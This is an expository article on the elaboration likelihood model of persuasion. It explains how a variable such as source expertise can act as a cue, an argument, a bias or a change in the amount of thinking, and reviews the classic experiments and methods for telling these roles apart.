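# How one variable can persuade in several ways: the multiple-roles claim of the elaboration likelihood model

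## The elaboration likelihood model and its claim about multiple roles

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion from social psychology. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it from the late 1970s onward and published it as seven postulates in 1986. According to the model, people sometimes weigh the arguments in a persuasive message and sometimes reach a judgment in a quicker way that leaves the arguments largely unexamined. Researchers in advertising, marketing and health communication have widely adopted this distinction. Another, less familiar part of the theory is that a single variable, such as the speaker's expertise, can work in either of these ways, and in a couple of others, depending on the circumstances. A variable here is anything about the speaker, message, audience or setting that might alter how far people agree.

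### The trouble with experts

By the 1970s, experiments no longer supported the simple and common assumption, which goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, that experts persuade better than non-experts. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, cite Kelman and Hovland (1953) for the expected advantage, Rhine and Severance (1970) for no effect, and a 1978 paper for the reverse. Nearly every other variable that psychologists had studied also seemed to raise persuasion in some experiments, lower it in others and do nothing in the rest. In 1977 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, looking over the field, complained of a "reigning confusion in the area".

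The reversals don't all seem to have the same cause. *The persuasive effects of source credibility* (Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt, 1978) reported two experiments that identified conditions under which a highly credible speaker did better than a less credible one, worse, or no differently. It concluded that the listener's initial opinion was an important part of the explanation. The paper interpreted the results through the "cognitive response" view, which holds that people are persuaded more by the thoughts they have while taking in a message than by the message itself. On that view, credibility can help or hurt. Someone inclined to object may drop her objections when an expert is speaking. Someone already inclined to agree may feel no need to think of supporting reasons while an expert makes the case for her, and so may end up less convinced than if the speaker had been less credible.

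A year earlier, Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, had found another way for high credibility to reduce persuasion. When people could use their own behaviour as a guide to their attitudes, a speaker of low credibility produced more favourable attitudes than a highly credible one. Without that guide, high credibility did not reduce persuasion. They explained this partly by self-perception theory, the theory that people infer their attitudes from what they have done. If I go along with a request from somebody I have no reason to trust, I can't easily attribute my compliance to his authority, so I infer that I must have agreed with him.

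So the same surprising result had at least two explanations, and neither was that listeners simply disliked experts. One correction to the rule "experts persuade" probably couldn't cover both. Hastak and Park (1989), in *Mediating Processes for Source Credibility Effects in Advertising*, reviewed this literature for advertisers and argued that the findings fit together best if credibility affects attitudes through several distinct processes. They thought that which process operates depends on factors such as how much the audience cares about the product, what it already knows, and how much noise or time pressure it faces. Petty and Cacioppo had built their model on much the same idea.

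### How much people think

In the model, an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, an object, an issue, or oneself. Persuasion is a change in attitude that comes from exposure to a communication. Elaboration is careful thinking about information relevant to the merits of a claim. A person who elaborates compares what she reads with what she already knows, draws inferences, and reaches an overall view on that basis.

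People differ in how carefully they think about a persuasive message. Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum from no thought about the information to a full working-through of every argument. In their example, the US Secretary of the Treasury argues for a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own taxes under the proposed rules. Another supports the reform because the Secretary seems credible, and a third rejects it because it is a tax increase. The elaboration likelihood is how likely a person is to think carefully about the arguments, and it depends on both motivation and ability. Personal relevance raises motivation, as does a general liking for thinking, called need for cognition. Distraction, a text that is hard to follow and a lack of knowledge about the topic all lower ability. A highly motivated reader who lacks the ability may still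 have to rely on shortcuts.

Attitudes change by the central route when people weigh the merits of the information, and by the peripheral route when people rely on a shortcut or an association without weighing the merits. The two routes are the ends of the continuum. Petty and Cacioppo treat them as convenient prototypes, with most real cases somewhere in between.

Elaboration is narrower than mental effort in general. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students sitting a multiple-choice exam. The diligent one relates each question to what she has learned about the subject. The unprepared one may also be concentrating hard, but on the thought that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "c" has already come up twice. He is using his knowledge of exams rather than of the subject, so by the model's definition he is not elaborating. The diligent student is elaborating, but she can still reason badly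 and choose the wrong answer.

### The postulates

The first two of the seven postulates cover ground already described: people want to hold correct attitudes, and the amount of thinking they will or can do to get there varies with the person and the situation. The seventh is about consequences. Attitudes that people reach mainly by the central route should last longer, predict behaviour better and hold up better against later counterarguments. The four in between deal with what a variable can do. In paraphrase, with their original numbers:

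3. A variable can change attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a peripheral cue, or by affecting how much people elaborate or in which direction.
4. Some variables change the amount of scrutiny in a relatively objective way, and they can either increase it or reduce it.
5. Other variables tilt the thinking, so that favourable thoughts (or unfavourable ones) come more readily. The tilt can lie in what the person would like to be true or in what she happens to know.
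6. As people become less willing or less able to scrutinise the arguments, peripheral cues carry relatively more weight in persuasion. As scrutiny increases, cues carry relatively less.

In the third postulate, an argument is any information a person treats as bearing on the merits of what she is judging, whether it comes from the text or from the source. This is much broader than the ordinary meaning, since a picture or a feeling can be an argument if the person thinks it bears on those merits. A peripheral cue is a feature that changes a judgment without any scrutiny of the arguments, perhaps through a pleasant association or a simple rule such as "experts are usually right".

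Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the contrast between the fourth and fifth postulates with two examples. A couple looking for their first mortgage want the best loan and don't care which bank offers it, so their thinking can follow the facts. Parents trying to decide whether their children are delinquents may think just as hard, but their thinking will probably be slanted because one of the answers is threatening. The model calls this kind of careful but slanted thinking biased processing. Petty and Cacioppo concede that purely objective or purely biased thinking may be rare.

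### From three parts to four roles

The last part of the third postulate, the "extent or direction" of elaboration, covers two different effects. Petty and Duane Wegener separated them when they restated the list in 1998, which gives four roles: a variable can be a cue, be an argument, bias thinking, or change the amount of thinking. (Later work added a fifth, an effect on how sure people are of their own thoughts.) The restatement also ties each role to a level of thinking, which makes the list usable for prediction.

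An example from Hastak and Park illustrates the roles side by side. An advertisement shows a physician eating a breakfast cereal and claims that the cereal is high in fibre and stays crunchy in milk.

When people think little about a message, the physician should serve as a cue. A shopper who barely glances at the page applies the rule that experts can be trusted and likes the cereal a little more, regardless of its fibre or crunchiness.

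When readers think carefully, Hastak and Park expect the physician to serve as an argument. Readers treat the fact that a doctor eats this cereal as one piece of information about its merits, alongside the two claims. The physician may also bias how readers interpret the claims. Hastak and Park's example does not include this role, but can easily be extended to do so. "High in fibre" is vague, and a reader who has noticed the doctor may take it to mean a medically worthwhile amount, when she would otherwise have suspected a marketing phrase. Both roles occur at the same level of thinking and increase agreement, so they are hard for an observer to tell apart.

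In the remaining role, the variable affects how much a person thinks about the message. This happens when nothing else has fixed the amount of thinking in advance. A reader with a diagnosed fibre deficiency will study the advertisement whoever is in it, and a reader with a screaming toddler will not study it at all. A reader who could go either way may decide that the text is worth reading because a physician appears in it, or she may read it less carefully because she concludes that a doctor has already checked the claims.

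This last role partly explains the original puzzle. A credible source that acts as a cue should raise agreement however good or bad the claims are. If the source instead makes people read more closely, strong claims become more persuasive and weak ones less so, which means an expert with a poor case can end up less persuasive than a non-expert. The same variable can therefore help, hurt or make no difference, and the model gives conditions for each. Every old reversal need not have come about this way, however. Dholakia and Sternthal's result, for example, seems to rest on what people inferred from their own behaviour, and their account does not require closer reading.

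Because the model allows a variable four roles, there is a risk that it could be made to fit any result after the fact. Pairing the roles with levels of thinking protects against this only if an investigator can establish the level of thinking without looking at the persuasion outcome.

### Source features are not always cues

Many summaries of the model mistakenly treat every feature of the speaker, such as expertise, attractiveness or fame, as a cue and every feature of the message as an argument. The 1986 book may have encouraged this mistake, because its well-known flowchart of the two routes lists attractive and expert sources as examples of peripheral cues. But the flowchart also lists the number of arguments as a peripheral cue. The number of arguments is a feature of the message, and a long list can impress someone who hasn't read any of it.

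A feature's role depends on how it relates to the thing being judged and the person judging it. In an advertisement for a seaside resort, a photograph of the beautiful coastline shows a large part of what the customer would be paying for, so a careful reader should treat it as an argument. In an advertisement for a new car, the same photograph has no bearing on the car's quality. It can still act as a cue by making a casual viewer feel warmly towards the car, or it can put a careful viewer in a mood to read the specifications favourably.

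In their own example, Petty and Cacioppo keep the product the same and change the audience. They imagine a magazine advertisement for a cigarette brand, "Calboros", in which a man and a woman ride horses through majestic mountains. Below them is a headline introducing twenty reasons why the brand is best, followed by the statements themselves.

| Audience | What moves them | Role | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
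| Smokers over fifty | The twenty statements, if they make a good case on health | Argument | Health matters to their choice of brand |
| Teenage smokers | The rugged scenery | Argument | The brand's image is the main thing they want from it |
| Non-smokers over fifty | The scenery | Peripheral cue | They don't care about the product, but the picture is pleasant |
| Teenage non-smokers | The twenty statements | Peripheral cue | There seem to be a lot of reasons |

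The role of each feature depends on who is looking, so neither is "the peripheral part" of the advertisement for everyone. The picture serves as an argument for the teenager who smokes and as a cue for the older person who doesn't. The statements serve as an argument for the older smoker and, because of their number, as a cue for the teenage non-smoker.

Alongside the cigarette thought experiment, Petty and Cacioppo cite a 1985 study by Snyder and DeBono on self-monitoring, which is roughly how much people care about the impression they make. Snyder and DeBono showed people who scored high or low on a self-monitoring scale three advertisements, each with one version that sold an image and another that sold the product's attributes. Both versions of one advertisement showed a man and a woman smiling at each other over coffee in a candlelit room. The image version had a slogan about turning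 a chilly night into a cozy evening, while the attribute version described a blend of coffee, chocolate and mint. High self-monitors said they would pay more for products with the image advertising, and low self-monitors said they would pay more for those with the attribute advertising. Snyder and DeBono concluded that both groups were on the central route, each attending to what it regarded as the merits of the product, and Petty and Cacioppo agreed.

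That reading is plausible, but the prices alone don't establish it. High self-monitors might have scrutinised the image as a real benefit of the coffee, or they might just have found the slogan attractive and given it no further thought. Either would raise the price they were willing to pay. The experiment does show that people differ in which content persuades them, so we can't separate arguments from cues just by looking at the ad.

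Reasoning about the source is harder to classify. Suppose a listener notices that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, infers that he must be honest, and accepts his conclusion. She has done some reasoning, but Petty and Cacioppo assign this to the peripheral route because none of it was about the merits of his proposal. Hastak and Park's careful cereal-buyer also reasons from a fact about the source, who is a physician, yet they count that fact as an argument. The difference must be that the cereal-buyer treats the physician's endorsement as information about the cereal and weighs it with everything else, while the listener treats the speaker's honesty as a reason not to weigh the merits. This difference is real but small, and in a given case it may not be visible in anything the person says or does.

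### The trade-off is about cues, not about variables

The sixth postulate, which Petty and Cacioppo describe as a tradeoff, is often conflated with the multiple-roles claim. It concerns a process in which simple rules and associations should have relatively less influence on people's conclusions as they scrutinise the arguments more. Consistent with this, Hastak and Park report that Kiesler and Mathog (1968) found strong effects of source credibility on attitudes only when listeners were highly distracted.

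Under the trade-off postulate, expertise can still matter when people pay attention. Its effect as a cue should fade as people think more, but it can still serve as an argument or bias how people read the other arguments. Its total effect could shrink, stay about the same, or in principle grow. A large effect of expertise among careful readers therefore doesn't refute the postulate, and a small one doesn't prove that expertise is only ever a cue.

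Hastak and Park found plenty of evidence that credibility affects attitudes directly when people think little, and much less when they think a lot. They suspected that careful readers usually find the message's arguments more relevant than its source, so the arguments overshadow it. When involvement is high, very strong or very weak messages may eliminate the effect of credibility. If that is right, expertise is most likely to act as an argument when the message is of middling quality, and experiments that use only excellent and terrible arguments will tend to miss it.

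Two effects of the same size can also differ in how long they last. Under the seventh postulate, liking for the cereal that came from a glance at the doctor should fade without reminders, while liking that came from weighing the doctor along with the fibre should last with fewer exposures. Hastak and Park drew advice for advertisers from this prediction but noted that little evidence supported it. Several older studies had shown that the effects of credibility decay quickly, but none had established that its subjects were using the peripheral route. The only study they knew of that showed faster decay under peripheral processing, by Shelly Chaiken in 1980, had varied the source's attractiveness rather than its credibility.

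## How to tell which role a variable is playing

Suppose an experimenter attributes a message to an expert and agreement rises. Any of the four roles could have produced that rise, so its size reveals very little. To identify the role, an investigator needs a design in which the roles would lead to different results. Another chapter of the 1986 book, *Methodological Factors in the ELM*, sets out Petty and Cacioppo's ways of assessing argument quality, cues and elaboration. Combined with the later list of four roles, they suggest a procedure:

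1. Judge how much the audience will think about the message before the variable comes in.
2. Cross the variable with strong, ambiguous and weak arguments, so that each kind of message appears both with it and without it.
3. Ask people to list the thoughts they had about the message.
4. Test whether those thoughts carry the variable's effect on attitudes, or whether something else does.

Anyone trying to identify a variable's role has to judge how much people are thinking before the variable appears, because it may itself change how much they think. Someone who measures the audience's attention only after an expert has appeared can't tell how much of that attention the expert caused.

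In the laboratory, experimenters usually control how much participants think about a message. A much-copied design comes from a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, which the psychologists Brady and Van Bavel describe in a teaching video. Students hear a taped proposal that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate. Half of them learn that the policy would start next year, and half that it would start in ten years, long after they have left. Within each half, some hear statistics from other universities and others hear anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who took the exam and now has a prestigious academic post. The experimenters attribute the tape either to a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The students, who believe they are assessing the quality of the recordings, then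 rate their agreement with the proposal from 1 to 11.

The starting date is unrelated to who made the tape, so it sets the level of thinking independently of the expert. But the design has no ambiguous arguments, so it would miss a bias that appears only when the evidence is unclear.

Raising personal relevance is also an imperfect way to increase thinking. In *Intricacies of the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a later chapter of the book, Petty and Cacioppo suggest that at very high levels of personal relevance or repetition, thinking may shift from objective to biased because people become motivated to reject the proposal. For example, a student who faces the exam in six months may think hard, but mainly about how to avoid it.

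### The pattern each role leaves

A small equation makes the expected patterns easier to compare. It is an illustration, not a published equation, and nobody has fitted it to data:

A = e(qQ + aS + bS(1 − |Q|)) + (1 − e)cS, with e = e0 + dS

A is the attitude, with 0 as neutral. Q is +1 for strong arguments, 0 for ambiguous ones and −1 for weak ones. S is 1 if the variable (an expert, say) is present and 0 if absent. A share e of the judgment, between 0 and 1, comes from careful thinking, and the rest comes from shortcuts. The value of e before the expert appears is e0.

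In the equation, q is the weight of the arguments in the message. The expert's weight is a as an argument, b as a source of bias and c as a cue, and d is the change the expert makes in the share of thinking. The term (1 − |Q|) equals 1 for ambiguous arguments and 0 for the others, so the equation assumes that bias operates only where the evidence leaves room for interpretation, which is probably too simple.

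Here q is 4 throughout, and only one role is active at a time. When the expert acts as a cue and there is little thinking (e = 0.1), strong arguments alone give an attitude of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The expert adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, for a total of 2.2. The other entries are calculated the same way. Each arrow points from the attitude without the expert to the attitude with the expert.

| Role | Settings | Strong arguments | Ambiguous arguments | Weak arguments | Change due to the expert |
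|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | e = 0.1, c = 2 | 0.4 → 2.2 | 0 → 1.8 | −0.4 → 1.4 | +1.8, +1.8, +1.8 |
| Amount of thinking | e0 = 0.4, d = 0.3 | 1.6 → 2.8 | 0 → 0 | −1.6 → −2.8 | +1.2, 0, −1.2 |
| Bias | e = 0.9, b = 2 | 3.6 → 3.6 | 0 → 1.8 | −3.6 → −3.6 | 0, +1.8, 0 |
| Argument | e = 0.9, a = 1 | 3.6 → 4.5 | 0 → 0.9 | −3.6 → −2.7 | +0.9, +0.9, +0.9 |

An expert who serves as a cue raises agreement by the same amount whether the arguments are strong, weak or ambiguous, which is a main effect. An expert who makes people think more widens the gap in agreement between the strong and weak messages from 3.2 to 5.6 and doesn't change agreement with the ambiguous one. If the expert makes people think less (d = −0.3), the gap narrows to 0.8 and agreement with the weak message rises by 1.2. An expert who biases people's thinking raises agreement most for the ambiguous message. An expert who serves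 as an argument raises agreement equally for all three messages, as a cue does.

The cue and the argument are therefore the easiest pair to confuse. In the table, we can tell them apart by the gap between strong and weak messages, which is 0.8 in the cue row and 7.2 in the argument row. The gap shows how much people were thinking, and we can use the model to infer the likely role from that. But the lift has the same shape in both rows, and at a moderate level of thinking the gap no longer helps either. At e = 0.5, a cue with c = 2 and an argument with a = 2 both add exactly 1 in every column.

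One way to tell a cue from an argument is to vary how much people think. As e goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the lift from a cue with c = 2 falls from 1.8 to 0.2, while the lift from an argument with a = 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Another way is to vary how relevant the feature is to what people are judging. If careful readers respond to the coastline photograph in the resort ad but ignore it in the car ad, it was probably serving as an argument. A cue should work about equally well in both ads.

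An experimenter who leaves out some of the columns can also mistake one role for another. If all the arguments are strong, an expert who increases thinking raises agreement by 1.2 and looks like a cue. If they are all weak, the same expert seems to backfire, and averaging over both kinds of message shows no effect. If they are all ambiguous, a cue among inattentive readers and a bias among careful ones look the same, because both add 1.8.

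Bias and argument are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. If the source matters little when a message is very good or very bad, as Hastak and Park suspected, an expert who serves as an argument will affect attitudes most when the message is of middling quality, which is the same pattern that bias produces. Attitude ratings alone can't distinguish the two roles in that case, so the investigator has to look at what people were thinking.

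### Strong and weak arguments as a measure of scrutiny

The model's main measure of thinking is the argument-quality effect, which is the gap in agreement between strong and weak messages. Under the definition of objective elaboration in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, closer scrutiny should make the merits of good arguments and the flaws of bad ones more apparent, so a wider gap suggests more scrutiny. One advantage is that people don't have to report on their own thinking.

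It also has weaknesses. The size of the gap depends on the particular arguments, so comparisons make sense only between groups that read the same ones. Strong bias can hide careful thinking, because a reader determined to reject a proposal will find fault with its good arguments too. Changes in the gap may also be small. The large replication project Many Labs 3 tested whether the gap is wider among people high in need for cognition, as the model predicts. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that among 2,365 participants strong arguments did better than weak ones, but the predicted difference in the gap was not reliably distinguishable from zero.

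Luttrell, Petty and Xu then tested some possible faults in that protocol and obtained the predicted difference with a revised one. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a further replication of their improved design with 1,219 people in nine places. The difference appeared again but was much smaller, with an f² of 0.025, which means it explained variation equal to about 2.5 per cent of what remained unexplained. A study needs roughly 315 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. With 145, the number in the 1981 exam experiment, the chance is slightly under half. An investigator who sees no change in the gap in a small study has therefore learned little about whether the variable changes thinking.

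The communication scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson raised a more basic objection, that Petty and Cacioppo define argument quality by its effects. Petty and Cacioppo pretest their arguments by asking people to think carefully about a message. They call the message strong if the resulting thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe argued that researchers can't conclude that better arguments persuade careful people more unless they have a standard of good argument that doesn't depend on how people respond.

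O'Keefe had made the point more sharply in a 1990 book, which *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes. He thought the finding that strong arguments work better when people think carefully was rather like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". If an experiment failed to show this effect, researchers would conclude that they had got the arguments or the level of thinking wrong, and would keep the model.

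This seems right as a criticism of the claim that good arguments persuade careful people, but it does less to undermine the diagnosis of roles. The pretest establishes how people react to the arguments when they think hard, and the experiment then tests whether people react that way in another situation. The definition doesn't determine whether the gap between strong and weak arguments will widen when the exam is due next year, or when an expert proposes it. *The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* fairly criticizes researchers for treating argument quality as an expedient methodological tool instead of a meaningful concept, but such a tool is enough to diagnose a variable's role.

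The circularity is still a problem when no gap appears, because the investigator can't tell whether the readers were careless or the arguments don't work as a probe of scrutiny. One remedy is to ask a separate group from the same population to think carefully about the arguments. If the gap appears in that group, the arguments do work, and readers who showed no gap probably didn't scrutinize them.

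The labels "strong" and "weak" also seem to reflect more than the pretest. For the 2002 paper, two judges examined eighteen of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for the senior exam, using a checklist from argumentation theory that included whether a claimed benefit had other plausible explanations. About 90 per cent of the answers were favourable and 3 per cent unfavourable for the strong arguments, compared with 71 per cent and 25 per cent for the weak ones.

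It is less clear which differences ordinary readers notice. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, distinguished argument strength, how likely a claimed consequence is, from argument valence, how desirable it is. When participants rated Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the strong and weak sets differed only in desirability. This is plausible, since the strong set mentions higher starting salaries and the weak set mentions more student anxiety.

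The 2002 researchers followed this up with an experiment on sixty students at the University of Nijmegen. They kept the promised benefits of an exam the same and weakened only the support for them. For example, both versions reported that grades had risen by 34 per cent at a university with the exam, but the weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. The weaker support made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who expected to face the exam.

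The experiment had only fifteen people in each group, and its manipulation of involvement reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a one-tailed test, so the null result is weak evidence on its own. The thoughts participants listed are stronger evidence, since only 2 out of 302 mentioned any of the flaws. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied involvement, likelihood and desirability separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, and also found that arguments with more desirable consequences persuaded better.

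A reader can think hard about whether she would like a result without asking whether the evidence supports it. So if the strong and weak arguments in a test differ only in their logic, a small difference in how well they persuade doesn't show that people weren't thinking. The weak arguments need flaws that this audience will notice when it thinks carefully.

### Listed thoughts and other measures

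Listing thoughts is the most direct way to find out how participants thought about a message. After the message, they write down their thoughts about it, and then they or independent judges mark each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The students at Nijmegen had about three minutes to write and marked their own thoughts. The number of thoughts about the issue roughly measures how much people elaborated, and the balance between favourable and unfavourable ones shows the slant of their thinking.

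The number of thoughts people list is a less trustworthy measure than their slant, or how favourable the thoughts are. Asking people to list their thoughts may prompt some they would never have had otherwise, and a talkative person may fill the page after a quick skim. But a favourable slant can come either from weighing good arguments or from reading bad ones generously. To distinguish objective from biased thinking, researchers have to compare the slant across strong, ambiguous and weak messages.

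The slant of the thoughts can also reflect unintended effects of the experiment. At Nijmegen, the more involved students listed fewer favourable thoughts than the less involved ones, whichever arguments they read. The researchers attributed this to a heavy exam being less appealing to students who have to sit it. Their manipulation of relevance may have changed how attractive the proposal was, as well as how motivated students were to think about it.

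A memory test cannot replace a list of a person's thoughts because, as Petty and Cacioppo point out, someone on the peripheral route may understand and recall everything in a message. In the model, the important connection is between a person's own thoughts about the issue and her attitude.

Researchers also look at how closely attitudes correlate with how favourable people's thoughts are. The correlation should be high when people base their attitudes on their thinking, and lower when they rely on a cue. But a person who has already decided that she likes a proposal can easily come up with favourable thoughts to justify it, and the correlation will be just as high. In the Nijmegen experiment, thoughts and attitudes had a substantial correlation of 0.59, even though the support for the arguments made no difference and almost nobody commented on its flaws. The correlation therefore doesn't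 show that the students had examined the evidence.

Reading time is easy to collect without disturbing readers. Longer reading may mean closer scrutiny, but it may also mean confusion, boredom or an interruption. In an example from Petty and Cacioppo, distracting labels embedded in a text make it take more effort to read but may also make its arguments harder to evaluate. Reading time is more useful as support for another measure than as evidence by itself.

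Some researchers ask people how hard they thought. Lindenberger (2025), in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?*, calls this a subjective measure, as opposed to objective ones such as thought listings. To give a rating, a person has to know how much she thought and judge whether that counts as a lot. Lindenberger tried to manipulate actual and perceived thinking separately to see whether each makes attitudes more resistant to later persuasion. He found no clear evidence of separate effects in two studies, which he attributes partly to manipulations that may have been too weak. The studies leave open how much the effects of actual and perceived thinking differ, but they give no reason to treat a self-rating as a measure of actual thinking.

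None of these measures is good enough alone, but they fail for different reasons, so a conclusion is more credible when they agree. If strong arguments persuade people much more than weak ones, the thoughts people list are about the arguments, and those thoughts predict their attitudes, then it is reasonable to conclude that they were thinking carefully.

### Finding out what carries the effect

The last step is to test for mediation. A mediator is something that the variable changes and that in turn changes the attitude. If an expert leads people to have more favourable thoughts about a proposal, and those thoughts make them like it more, the thoughts mediate the expert's effect. The investigator estimates how much the expert changes the thoughts, how well the thoughts predict attitudes among people who had the same source, and how much of the expert's effect on attitudes remains after accounting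 for the thoughts.

The multiple-roles claim predicts moderated mediation, in which the mediator that carries an effect depends on a further condition, here how much people think. When people think little, the expert's effect should pass through something like a quick impression of credibility, and their thoughts about the proposal should hardly change. When they think a lot, the effect should pass through their thoughts about its merits.

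The illustrative equation shows why the investigator has to test a variable's role separately at each level of thinking. If we set both a and c to 2 and leave out bias and changes in thinking, the expert adds 2 at every level of thinking. At e = 0.1, 1.8 of that comes from the expert's role as a cue and 0.2 from the role as an argument. At e = 0.9, the shares are reversed. An experimenter who checks only whether relevance changes the size of the expert's effect will find that it doesn't, and may wrongly conclude that the expert works the same way on everyone.

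A test of mediation can also change how we interpret the argument-quality effect. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin proposed in *Current Research in Social Psychology* that strong arguments may persuade partly because they make the speaker seem expert. A student who hears a tape full of statistics may decide that whoever made it knows the subject, and agree for that reason. Reimer and his colleagues argue that the results of the 1981 exam experiment can be interpreted this way.

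In one study, perceived expertise carried part of the effect of argument quality on attitudes. It tended to carry more of the effect among people who rated their own expertise as low, a case of moderated mediation. These people have to take in enough of the message to notice that it sounds knowledgeable, but they don't have to weigh its merits. Strong arguments can therefore persuade more than weak ones at least partly because people rely on how expert the speaker seems. An investigator who uses the difference between strong and weak arguments to identify a variable's role should also ask participants how expert the speaker seemed, even in conditions that give no information about the source.

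Mediation analysis can't rule out, even with better statistics, that the attitude may have come first and the thoughts afterwards, because the experimenter assigns the expert at random but only measures the thoughts. A stronger test interferes with the thinking, for instance by giving some participants a distracting task while they listen. Distraction should shrink the expert's effect if that effect depends on thoughts about the merits, but should leave it intact or make it larger if the expert is serving as a cue.

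## Expertise as a shortcut, and as a reason to read more closely or less

The senior-exam experiment is the standard evidence that an expert can serve as a peripheral cue. It improved on an experiment by Chaiken (1980), which varied the speaker's likability and whether the message contained two arguments or six. When the topic mattered to the participants, six arguments changed their opinions more than two did, and likability made no difference. When the topic mattered little, only likability made a difference. In a second experiment, one argument from a likable speaker persuaded people with little at stake more than five arguments from an unlikable one.

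Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, found a gap in this evidence for two routes. A listener can notice that there are six arguments without evaluating any of them, and side with whoever has more. Chaiken's involved participants may also have relied on a cue, the number of arguments. Petty and colleagues therefore gave everyone eight arguments and varied their quality, which should affect only someone who has thought about the arguments.

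### An expert as a shortcut

The 145 participants, undergraduates at the University of Missouri, each sat in a cubicle and heard the tape over headphones. The same man spoke on every tape, so the students knew only from the background information whether the report came from the national commission or the high-school class. Two sources, two starting dates and two versions of the message made eight groups of about eighteen students.

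Petty and colleagues measured attitudes with the 11-point agreement rating and four scales, such as good to bad. They standardised the two measures and averaged them, so in the table below 0 is about average and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above that.

| Message and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert | 0.61 | −0.12 |
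| Weak arguments, expert | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert | −0.58 | −0.64 |

For students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by about 1.1 on average, while the expert was more persuasive than the non-expert by only about 0.1. For students who would have left long before it, the effect of argument strength fell to about 0.3 and the effect of expertise rose to about 0.7. This is the trade-off in the sixth postulate. The drop in the effect of argument strength was statistically fairly secure (p < 0.02), but the rise in the effect of expertise only just reached significance (F = 3.92, with about 3.91 needed).

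The students also had four minutes to write down the arguments they remembered. Those with a distant exam remembered about as many as those with an imminent one, and the number remembered barely correlated with agreement (0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one). So the students with nothing at stake apparently took in the arguments but thought about them less. The only evidence that they thought less is the argument-quality effect, since Petty and colleagues didn't ask students to list their thoughts.

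The result is less clear evidence about experts than textbook summaries suggest. A pure cue should raise agreement equally for strong and weak arguments. With the exam ten years away, the expert source raised it by 0.52 for strong arguments and 0.89 for weak ones, so the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank from 0.52 when the tape came from the high-school class to 0.15 when it came from the commission. Perhaps the commission's name also made indifferent students listen less critically. With eighteen people in a group, though, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and it was not statistically reliable.

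It is also unclear how much of the 0.7 difference was due to the expert. Petty and colleagues later surveyed another 18 students who had heard no tape, and their average attitude was −0.18. Among students with a distant exam, those who heard the expert averaged about 0.5 above this baseline and those who heard the non-expert about 0.2 below it. None of these groups differed reliably from the baseline on its own. Some of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore have been reluctance to take advice on university policy from a high-school class. Adding an expert to a message that previously had no named source would probably change attitudes by less than the full difference between an expert and a poor source.

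The third difficulty is that the description of the source was a fairly weak manipulation. On an 11-point scale, students rated the speaker's qualifications at 6.8 if they thought the report came from the commission and 5.7 if they thought it came from the class. Argument quality made a much bigger difference to this rating, which was 7.6 for strong arguments and 4.9 for weak ones. This is the pattern behind Reimer's suggestion that good arguments make a speaker seem expert. The expert hardly affected the students who faced the exam, but a more impressive one might have influenced even them. The result is therefore poor evidence that people who think carefully ignore expertise.

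Still, the main pattern doesn't depend on this one experiment. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed students a magazine advertisement that featured either sports celebrities or average citizens. The endorsers mattered more when students had little involvement with the product, and argument quality mattered more when they had a lot. In a field experiment, *Persuasive communication of risk information* (1991), highly credible sources persuaded people more than less credible ones when elaboration likelihood was low, but credibility had no effect when it was high. Fourteen months later, almost none of the change remained. What remained was in the high-elaboration group, and the researchers attributed it entirely to people with a high need for cognition. This only slightly supports the prediction that attitudes last longer when people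 have thought about them.

Petty and colleagues also cite two older experiments that found credibility mattered more when involvement was low. One is Rhine and Severance (1970), which the 1986 book lists as a case where expertise had no effect, though its effect apparently depended on how much the audience had at stake. The early persuasion experiments mostly used topics that mattered little to their participants, and Petty and colleagues suspect that this is why so many of them emphasised the speaker over the arguments.

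Cues should also gain influence when people are willing to think but unable to. Kiesler and Mathog's finding that credibility mattered mostly to highly distracted listeners fits this, as does work on what people already know. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe research in which people either received a message they disagreed with or had a chance to infer their opinion from something they had recently done. People who could recall relevant information apparently used it to criticise the message or discount the behaviour, and their opinions changed little. Those with little such information tended to move towards whatever the message or their behaviour suggested.

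A meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) found that a source's credibility matters more when people are forming an attitude than when they already have one. People new to a subject may use credibility as a shortcut because they have nothing else to go on, or they may be reading carefully and treating an expert's word as the best evidence available. Either would produce this result, so it doesn't establish that they are taking a shortcut.

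### When credibility makes people listen more closely

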